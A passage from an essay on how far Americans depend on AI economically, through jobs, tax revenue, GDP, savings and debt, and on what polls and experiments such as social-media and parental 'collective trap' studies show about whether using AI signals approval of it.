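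Builders' jobs also depend on AI, but only while there are more data centres to build. Builders therefore have more reason to oppose a freeze on growth than to defend the centres they have finished.

Once a data centre is built, the local government has a larger stake in it than the builders do. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has the world's greatest concentration of data centres. It taxes the computers inside them every year, which lets it keep taxes lower for homeowners, including those who dislike AI and the noise and power lines that come with it. Only part of this revenue depends on AI, since many of the data centres predate the AI boom and run ordinary websites and business software.

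Computers lose value quickly, so Loudoun County's revenue from data centres holds up only while operators keep replacing them. Under a freeze, operators would still need to replace machines to run existing systems, so the county would mostly lose the growth it was hoping for. If a withdrawal emptied the buildings, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services. A county that has just approved its first data centre is more exposed to a freeze, because the revenue it has planned for doesn't exist yet.

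Workers displaced by AI should have the opposite effect, but so far they are a small part of the workforce, as are the people who owe their jobs to AI. Carollo and colleagues find small, mixed effects on employment, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers.

### Savings and borrowed money

Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the United States produces. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but about three quarters of that went on imports, mostly computers, and imports don't count as American production. The building boom alone has therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

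The stock market adds about the same amount, because people whose shares have gone up feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. With that included, Furman's estimate is 0.6% of GDP, or about $200 billion a year. That is roughly $600 for each American, and close to the $183 billion in value that users get from access to chatbots. The two amounts hardly overlap, because GDP leaves out most of the value of a free product. A withdrawal would threaten both, while a freeze would mainly threaten the $200 billion.

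Many people hold a stake in AI through funds that buy the whole market. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. By those figures, the seven now make up about a quarter of the market, up from about a seventh at the end of 2022. If the retired teacher has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the American market, about $25,000 of it is in those seven companies. Funds that hold shares from many countries are less exposed, but the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that AI companies have made some global indices more concentrated too.

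Lenders also have a growing stake in AI. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI companies' borrowing was adding to financial risk. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that the large companies building data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year. The wider AI sector was borrowing more than most governments, including Britain's. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

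Companies in the AI sector guarantee, supply and invest in one another, which makes their financing circular. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia backs the obligations of other companies that buy in the same supply chain. If one customer can't pay, its supplier, guarantor and their lenders can all lose money together. Much of this is hard to see from outside. Roche estimates that the biggest AI companies owe about $600 billion in debt and leases on their balance sheets and have promised a further $2.4 trillion that does not appear there. The Bank puts the total exposure of the data-centre companies alone above $4 trillion.

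The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that doubts about AI companies had helped push major share indices down 4% to 6% over three months, with little effect on other markets so far. The Bank is worried about a larger fall. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports that in July the Bank estimated a sharp fall in AI shares could lower British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points. An American crash would therefore hurt the British economy, and perhaps so would an American freeze on AI, on which British citizens would have no vote.

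### Would a reversal cause a recession?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Donald Trump on AI, made the best-known political use of such figures. In November 2025 he wrote that "A reversal would risk recession" and that the country could not afford to go backwards. Asianet Newsable traces the remark to a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had produced nearly half of America's economic growth in the first half of that year. Some readers thought he was preparing the ground for a rescue of AI companies, but he replied that he opposed one and thought it unnecessary.

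Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Sacks said he had sold others at a cost to himself and that government ethics officials had approved the arrangement.

By May 2026, after leaving the post, he had gone further. Bove quotes him saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", because AI had supplied 75% of first-quarter growth. The figure comes from national accounts, which show the economy growing at a rate of 2%, with investment in computers, software and research contributing 1.52 percentage points.

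The calculation overstates AI's part in two ways. It counts all software and research spending, whether or not it relates to AI, and it counts imported computers as if Americans had made them. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP doesn't change. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, made this point in TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*, where he described AI investment's effect on American growth in 2025 as "basically zero".

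Growth figures also don't measure how much the economy would have grown without AI. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's finding that investment in computers and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. He added that the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, because lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries.

A year later Furman tested the idea in a model that the Federal Reserve's staff has used since 1996. He found that if the building boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. An economy growing at 2% would slow to about 1.5%. He describes this as "nothing resembling a recession".

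Other economists are gloomier. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who studies the financing of data centres, told Columbia Business School that "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". The objection about imports also applies to this claim, insofar as it rests on investment's contribution to growth. The higher estimates in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, by Bivens for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, attribute about one percentage point of growth to AI, two thirds of it through the wealth effect. Since the economy's sustainable growth rate is probably a little under 2%, losing that point would take the country "halfway to recession".

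Only a much bigger fall in the markets would push the economy into recession. Forbes BiH's *Pravi razlog zbog kojeg Trump snažno gura razvoj umjetne inteligencije* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Fitch has modelled a 35% drop in American shares over six months, which leads to a recession in which GDP shrinks by about 1.5%. Fitch does not consider this the most likely outcome. If the seven companies lost everything they have gained since ChatGPT's launch, the market would fall by about a sixth, half as far as in Fitch's scenario.

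So the answer depends mostly on whether trouble in AI shares would spread. Furman's simulation removes the investment and the share gains, and lets the central bank cut interest rates to limit the damage. It does not include the chain of company and lender failures that the Bank of England fears. Furman calls it one model and not the definitive truth. Sacks's November 2025 claim that a reversal would risk a recession is defensible if the risk is a financial crisis. His May 2026 claim is not defensible, because even Fitch's bad case is a recession of a familiar size and no estimate here comes near halting the economy.

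The risk to savers is also a weak reason to keep going. Investors could lose faith in AI's profits even without a government freeze, and continuing the buildout would leave savers with more to lose if that happened. If data-centre spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, Furman estimates that its contribution to GDP will reach about 0.7% by the end of 2028, more than twice the present figure, before counting any further rise in shares. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. On either forecast, a freeze would cost less now than in two years, so the cost of stopping will seem a stronger argument against a freeze each year, even if the dangers of superintelligence grow just as fast.

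Sacks put the political version of his case this way: "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." This assumes that people who gain from the boom know it, and would rather keep the gain than stop the technology. But people can depend on AI economically without knowing it, so their exposure doesn't show what they think of it. The teacher may not know that a quarter of her fund is in seven companies, and the half million people who would otherwise be unemployed can't tell that they are among them. The costs are just as hard to trace. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and other goods enough to push up inflation, but a family paying more for a laptop or a mortgage may not connect it with AI.

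## What surveys show about use and approval

Few people can tell how much of their savings depends on AI, but most know whether they use a chatbot. American pollsters have asked about ChatGPT every year since 2023, often in surveys that also ask what people think of AI. If using AI made people approve of it, approval should have risen along with use.

### Use has risen and approval has not

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The true rise is probably at least 16 points, because the 2024 figure included anyone who had ever used a chatbot, even once, while the 2026 figure covers only current users.

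In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. Looking twenty years ahead, 40% expected AI to harm society and 16% expected it to do good. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, where 31% expected harm and 23% expected benefit.

Since 2021 Pew has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Here are the answers from Pew Research Center (2026), next to the share of adults who use ChatGPT.

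| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 9% |

In 2022, 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Within a year, that share rose to 52%. Fewer than one adult in five had used ChatGPT by then, so most of the newly concerned were probably not users. Since then, use has more than doubled, but the share more concerned than excited has barely changed.

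Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey, found a sharper turn against AI. It compares 1,397 adults in March 2026 with a similar sample from April 2025. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, which is too large a change to be sampling error. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so it looks as if many people who had been undecided turned against AI.

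In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% think AI does more harm than good. Much of the difference is due to wording, because Gallup also offers the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% choose. The 39% is up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023, so the past year's change returned opinion to about where it had been.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the fastest growth in use, from 50% of adults in November 2024 to 72% in July 2026. The survey's 5,154 respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, so 72% may be too high. Confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at 46% overall, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Using chatbots is unlikely to have moved the two parties in opposite directions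 in under two years, so some of the measured opinion about AI is probably opinion about who is in power.

Polls that word the question differently find that most respondents think AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". *An AI hate wave is here* (Axios, 2026) cites a YouGov poll in May in which more than 70% chose "too quickly".

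Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. Axios cites Stanford University data in which the share of people worldwide who expect more good than harm from AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The rise is consistent with the idea that using AI makes people more favorable to it, but a single average over many countries can't separate the effect of use from other changes, such as faster economic growth or friendlier news coverage. The American survey series are longer and come with figures for use, and they don't show the same rise.

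### Users and non-users

Users differ from everyone else, though a flat national average could hide this. The best recent evidence is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Annenberg calls people heavy users if they used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and light users if they used it less. In the sample, 34% were heavy users and 21% had not used AI at all.

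| Share who say | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be good for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government regulates AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users are three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country, though they are evenly split on the question. They are most enthusiastic about things they may have seen for themselves, such as learning something with a chatbot's help. They are as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy, and a clear majority want more regulation. Views on regulation differ more by party than by use. The two parties have almost the same share of heavy users, but 80% of Democrats and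 58% of Republicans think the government does too little.

People also rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reprinted in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a wider gap than Annenberg does. The 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question, and they trusted the heads of AI companies more than Congress. Part of the difference between the surveys is that this group is smaller and more enthusiastic than Annenberg's heavy users. But differing definitions can't explain why two thirds of the network's heavy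 users would support a local data centre, compared with 17% of Annenberg's. Annenberg's smaller gaps deserve more weight because it recruits its panel by random sampling.

Users and non-users differ in many ways, so comparing their views is more useful after adjusting for some of these differences. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024 and asked how much they supported further development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had used a tool like ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher than those who had not, after adjusting for education, income, party, race, religion and attitudes to science and innovation. This difference was more than twice the gap between men and women. The published model does not adjust for age.

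*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) does adjust for age, along with gender, race, income, education and politics, and it covers something closer to superintelligence. It analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. After these adjustments, people with more exposure to AI were less willing to slow its development. But exposure did not predict support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on the data centres large enough to train it, or on sentient machines. The best predictor of support for those bans was how dangerous people thought AI was.

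The result is old, and the measure of exposure counted reading or hearing about AI as well as using it. Still, it fits the view that people judge AI products separately from the pursuit of superintelligence, and it is evidence against the idea that daily use alone weakens resistance to superintelligence.

### Why the gap does not show that use causes approval

People who already like AI are more likely to choose to use it. A research review by the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, cites a study of about 10,000 Americans in which use rose with education and income and fell with age. Palm and colleagues could adjust for education and income but not for earlier curiosity about AI, which is probably the most important difference between users and non-users.

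In Annenberg's survey from February and March 2026, heavy AI users were 12 points more likely than non-users to think AI would be good for the country. By its summer survey the gap had grown to 20 points, though the national figure had only moved from 17% to 18%. Over the same months, the share of adults who were heavy users fell from 38% to 34%, and the share who were non-users rose from 16% to 21%. If the people who cut back were the less enthusiastic ones, the remaining heavy users would look more enthusiastic even if nobody had changed their mind. Each group contains only a few hundred people, so chance may also explain part of the change.

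In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Grouping them with willing users could make the effect of willing use on approval look smaller than it is. Younger adults also use AI more and like it less, so comparing users with non-users of the same age might show a larger gap in approval than the raw comparison does.

The effect of use on approval could be smaller or larger than the gap suggests, but it is still possible to work out how much difference use could make.

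### What new users could add to approval

If using AI caused the whole of Annenberg's 20-point gap, taking up AI would make a person 20 percentage points more likely to think well of it. Among 1,000 adults, a rise in use from 33% to 49%, as in Pew's surveys, would then mean 160 more users and 32 more people who think well of AI, an increase of about 3 percentage points.

At the start there are 330 users, of whom 29% approve, and 670 non-users, of whom 9% approve. That makes 96 + 60 = 156 people, or 15.6%. At the end there are 490 users and 510 non-users, which makes 142 + 46 = 188 people, or 18.8%. Approval has risen by 3.2 points. The shortcut is to multiply the rise in use by the gap:

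0.16 × 20 = 3.2.

A change of about 3 points is roughly the margin of error of an ordinary national poll. That estimate is also generous, because it assumes every new user is a heavy user. Light users are only 5 points more likely than non-users to think AI will be good for the country. If the new users were all light users, the same growth in use would add 0.8 points.

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 11% to 9% over roughly the period in which use rose by 16 points. The share choosing "more good than harm" in Quinnipiac's polling fell by 4 points in a year. If new users were raising approval, other factors were lowering it by at least as much.

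The same calculation gives a rough ceiling on approval. If every American became a heavy user, and use caused the whole gap, 29% would think AI is good for the country and 29% would think it is bad. This assumes that people who have relied on AI for ten years will feel about it as today's heavy users do, which nobody can know yet. Deeper reliance could make people like AI more or resent it more.

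### Younger adults

Greater use of AI does not always bring greater approval. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. But 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

Opinion of AI has also worsened fastest among young adults. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI, up 24 points from 2021. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

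McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link young adults' rising concern about AI to fears that it will take jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of the youngest generation expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest. This fits the prediction that people who expect AI to replace them will turn against it, but young adults seem to worry more about the job market than about their own jobs. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 about losing one's own job or hours to AI, 29% of under-30s were worried, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49.

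### Using AI without knowing it

In all these surveys, a "user" is someone who knows they use AI. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, by Maese, reports a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 adults in late 2024. When Gallup asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. Gallup then asked about six common kinds of product that contain AI, including navigation apps, weather forecasts and streaming services, and found that 99% had used at least one in the past week. So about 64% of adults were mistaken or unsure about whether they used AI.

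Usage figures are a poor guide to agreement because people can use AI without knowing it. A driver who follows a navigation app, unaware that it involves AI, has not expressed a view about AI. Approval in the Gallup survey also depends on what counts as use. People who said they used AI were mostly more positive about its effects than people who said they didn't. When Gallup instead counted the AI products people used, those who used more were more hopeful about AI in medicine but more worried about false information.

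In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Respondents then marked twelve statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%, while random guessing would average 50%. Daily use seems to teach people how to get things out of a chatbot, which is a different skill from judging what the technology is or where it is going.

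Tested knowledge and self-rated knowledge of AI also go with different opinions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults and tested them on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% thought the risk of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But 46% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, similar to the 39% of low scorers who did. If consent has to be informed, people's confidence in their own knowledge may be a poor guide to whether they can give it.

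### Whether to build superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released that poll with the Statement, and 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI never, or not until it was safe. The institute has an interest in the result, but the description it showed respondents was reasonably balanced. It mentioned scientific discoveries far beyond human reach, and also that the AI might improve itself and that the move from expert-level to superhuman AI might take months or weeks. It ended with proponents' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. Still, people who had never thought about self-improving machines might well choose caution on first hearing of them. The interviews took place online between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

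The Future of Life Institute overstated one of its survey findings. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% favour the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin quotes him. The 64% is the better figure to use, because the 95% includes the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous and about 11% who were content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes.

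Daily users of AI were more permissive in this poll, and about 39% of them supported unrestricted development. But the three approaches they supported most were all forms of regulation, such as testing AI the way governments test medicines. People could support several approaches at once, and evidently did, since 52% of AI workers supported unrestricted development even though heavily regulated development was the group's favorite. Support for one approach is therefore weak evidence of what a person would choose if they could have only one.

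Later polls with different questions had similar results. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, and 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that shortly before the November 2026 elections, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That is lower than the 64% in the institute's poll, but the institute's poll covered all adults and offered "until it is safe" as an answer, so the two figures don't show a decline.

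The public is much less keen on stopping AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of about 2,000 adults, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The two findings are compatible, because a person can want ordinary AI to advance slowly and superintelligence to wait.

None of these polls told people what refusing would cost them. Blue Rose Research came closest when it asked what the government's priority should be as AI grows. Helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, was the choice of 58%, while 20% chose encouraging companies to keep innovating so that America outcompetes the world, even if jobs disappear. But the companies bear the cost in the first option. In the institute's poll, 70% said faster economic growth was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and in the Associated Press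 poll most adults rated growth as highly important in AI policy. The polls therefore don't settle whether voters would choose growth over caution, as David Sacks is betting. The electrician might answer differently if a pollster told her that a freeze would cost her $7,500 than if the pollster asked only whether superintelligence sounded safe.

### How much voters care

Public opposition to AI may not restrain anyone if nobody acts on it. Blue Rose Research asked voters about 39 issues, and AI came 29th in importance. In May 2026, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts to name the most important issue for Congress, and 1% chose AI (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines*, 2026).

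*Do Americans really hate AI?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who argues that it is "a big leap from negative sentiment to meaningful political action". Americans have disliked social media for ten years, he says, and none has followed. He thinks people outside the technology industry don't care about AI yet.

The effect of question wording gives him some support. When Blue Rose Research asked how people felt about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the future development of AI, without mentioning society, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The difference suggests that many people don't have firm views.

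Still, people seem to hold a fairly steady general attitude towards AI, though their answers depend on the question. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their two answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Their reports of how often they used AI, a more factual matter, correlated at 0.66.

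AI's low ranking is also less reassuring for the industry than it sounds. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in the same firm's polling. Most Americans rank guns and abortion below the cost of living, but the minority who care most about each issue vote on it. Blue Rose Research also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

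If opposition to AI is too weak to change votes, light users' goodwill is probably too weak to make them defend it. Hall expects a real backlash when unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI for it. Furman estimates that the AI boom has so far lowered unemployment slightly.

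## Experiments on use and on financial stakes

People who already like AI are often the first to adopt it, so researchers have run experiments that randomly assign people to use a product, own shares, or see particular facts. Some of these experiments also measure whether users want the product to exist.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 study of American college students and their use of TikTok and Instagram. The economists first measured the smallest payment each student would accept to go without the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it.

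According to the article's 2024 manuscript, a student saw an offer, say $100, and chose between taking it and keeping the account. Accepting brought a lower offer and refusing brought a higher one, until the answers fixed the student's price to within $20. If the researchers later picked that student, a computer would draw a sum at random. If the sum was above the student's price, the student would quit and receive that sum. Otherwise the student would keep the account and receive nothing. Students have no reason to exaggerate under this rule, because one who would quit for $40 but demands $80 gets nothing if the computer draws $60.

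The students then considered quitting along with others. In one arrangement, the researchers would also offer the other participants at the same university money to quit. In another, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participants quit together. The researchers would pay the others whatever they required, so this student wouldn't be making classmates quit without compensation. Students could ask for money to accept the second arrangement or offer to pay for it. These are the average answers of people who used each app.

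| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Other participants get offers to quit too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About nine in ten users wanted to be paid to quit alone, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to quit. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average amount people would have paid from $24 to $43.

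The researchers call a product like this a collective trap. People choose to use it because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had it. To put this exactly, let X be the share of other people who use the app. Let u(1, X) be how well off a student is using it, and u(0, X) how well off the same student is without it, both measured against a world where nobody has it, which counts as zero. A free app is a trap for that student when

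u(0, X) < u(1, X) < 0.

The student uses the app because quitting alone would be worse, but would prefer a world without it. For the average TikTok user in the study, u(1, X) is about −$24. Quitting alone would cost a further $55, so u(0, X) is about −$79. On these figures, TikTok's presence leaves someone who stays off it $79 worse off over four weeks, and joining recovers $55 of that.

Students mostly explained the damage as fear of missing out. In *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave it as their main reason for staying. To test whether a dislike of technology companies, or of people staring at their phones, could explain the results instead, the researchers ran the same procedure with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students still put a large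 positive value on these apps when asked about everyone losing them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The exact size of the trap is uncertain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the Instagram users who declined were less hostile to the app than those who joined. When the researchers asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, 33% said yes, far fewer than the 60% who would have paid for a campus-wide break. The researchers would carry out a campus-wide break only if two thirds of the university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, which suggests that the averages, if anything, understate the trap.

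The insurer that couldn't afford to rehire its call-centre staff was locked in by its own past decision, whereas a student in a collective trap is kept there by other people's decisions. One person can't make leaving the trap easier, but a rule that covers everyone can. The two kinds of dependence therefore have different political consequences. Uber's passengers wrote to city hall to protect the service, but trapped users might ask for a ban.

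The chatbot valuations by Brynjolfsson and colleagues correspond to the top row of the table, because each respondent imagined losing access alone. Ordinary valuations like these can't distinguish a trap from a useful product, since they make both TikTok and the navigation apps look valuable.

### Parents who would ban what they buy

Chatbots could become a trap in schoolwork because pupils compete for grades. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with parents of teenagers, run by three of the economists from the social media study and two others. The two main experiments took place in spring 2025 and included 1,992 parents from the United States, Canada and Britain.

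According to the 2025 working paper, each parent named the most they would pay for a $60, three-month premium subscription to a leading chatbot for their teenager. One parent in a hundred would receive either the subscription or a sum of money, under a rule like the one for the students. Parents answered four times, assuming in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

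In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use among other teenagers. It was about $11, or more than 60%, higher in the 80% scenario than in the 20% scenario. The subscription was the same in every scenario.

Before naming their prices, all these parents read that AI improves writing and language work while pupils are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI for a term scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it. Compared with the other parents, those who read about the experiment lowered their estimate of AI's effect on skills by about 16 percentage points, enough to turn an expected benefit into an expected harm. But they would still pay almost as much for the subscription. Their average price was 36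 cents lower, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about $2.50.

The warning did change what parents wanted for all students. The researchers asked, "Would you prefer if no student was allowed to use AI tools", with pupils learning as they had before. Of the parents who had not read the warning, 44% said yes, compared with 57% of those who had. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a summary from a German research cluster involved in the study, describes this as support for "school-wide rules or bans", but the question went further, to a world in which no student had AI.

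### The dilemma behind the parents' answers

The researchers compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had made it. In an invented example with two classmates, a parent gains 3 points if their child gets ahead of the other, loses 5 if their child falls behind, and loses 2 for the long-run harm AI does to their child's skills. The table shows one parent's results.

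| | Classmate does not use AI | Classmate uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Child does not use AI | 0 | −5 |
| Child uses AI | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

If the classmate abstains, using AI gives this parent 1 point instead of 0. If the classmate uses it, using AI gives −2 instead of −5. So each parent buys the subscription whatever the other does, and both end up with −2, though both would have had 0 if neither child had used AI. The subscription is also worth more when the classmate has one (3 points instead of 1), which fits how the parents' prices rose with other teenagers' use.

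Suppose a warning raises the parents' estimate of the harm from 1 point to 2. The result they expect when both children use AI falls from −1 to −2, so a ban looks better than before. But each parent still does better by buying, and when the classmate uses AI this remains true until the harm exceeds 5. Information about risk can therefore make people want a ban without making them stop buying AI.

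In this example, the warning makes the subscription worth one point less, so parents should offer a little less for it, but in the main experiment they hardly did. The warning lowered prices somewhat more in the second experiment, where nobody read about AI's benefits. Parents who have just read that AI helps with schoolwork may be thinking about keeping up, rather than about a distant harm, when they name a price.

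Another possible explanation is that parents might take wide use as a sign that the product is good. The researchers tested this by telling 674 American parents, truthfully, that surveys in their state had found either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers using AI. The higher figure had no clear effect on how good parents thought the chatbot was, or on their support for a ban. If parents had been treating wide use as evidence that AI was worth having, support for a ban should have fallen.

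The parents' own explanations were more mixed. The researchers asked 458 parents why they let their child use AI when they would prefer that no student could. The most common reason, mentioned by about 20%, was that their child might fall behind. Others said they allowed AI only outside schoolwork, limited its use, or had no control over it. A parent who allows AI for planning a birthday party but opposes it in lessons isn't in a trap. The researchers treat 20% as a lower bound because short written answers often leave out motives.

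Only half of the people who reached the question testing whether they understood the payment rule answered it correctly, and only they continued. They may be more calculating than most parents. Parents knew that only their answer for the rate closest to the real rate of use in their area would count. That rate was above 70% almost everywhere, so the answers for low rates had no money at stake, although parents thought every scenario quite likely.

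Schooling is also unusually competitive. Much of the value of a good grade comes from beating other students, while a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains just as much if the neighbours do too. Office work is somewhere in between, since colleagues compete for promotion but all benefit when the firm does well. Parents were also choosing for their children, and people tend to worry more about a child's long-term development than their own. An adult deciding about their own chatbot may have less interest in a collective ban.

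The working paper suggests that firms and countries may be in a similar race, adopting AI for fear of falling behind despite their concerns about it, but it tested only parents. The result for parents is still enough to refute the general claim that buying a product shows support for its spread. Most parents in the warned group would have preferred that no student had AI, yet on average the group would pay about as much for it as parents who had read no warning. This does not settle whether people in that position have consented to anything.

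### Wanting more than one admits

People's stated views can also understate what they want. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) asked 1,989 Americans about five uses of a chatbot: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Each person judged several hypothetical products that varied in purpose, price and other features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

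People were most interested in practical uses and least in romance. Making the product free raised interest sharply, but less for companionship. The researchers infer that wanting an AI friend or partner carries a stigma, which a lower price can't remove.

Ash and colleagues also found that respondents expected other people to be more interested than they said they were themselves, with the largest gap for the least respectable uses. They interpret this as stigma, since someone embarrassed to admit an interest can attribute it to others instead. After correcting for this, they estimate that a free romantic companion would benefit consumers overall, whereas the uncorrected answers had shown a loss. They call this the mirror image of the collective trap in social media, where the students used TikTok but wished it didn't exist, because people offered an AI partner turn down something they would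 enjoy if nobody judged them.

This gives Marc Andreessen's argument some support, since people sometimes want a thing more than they tell a pollster. But the gap may also arise because people overestimate how lonely or how fond of gadgets everyone else is. And the stigma Ash and colleagues describe concerns private uses, chiefly friendship and romance. Few people would be embarrassed to tell a pollster that they approve of AI research, so the result gives little reason to discount the polls on superintelligence.

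### Changing minds by using AI

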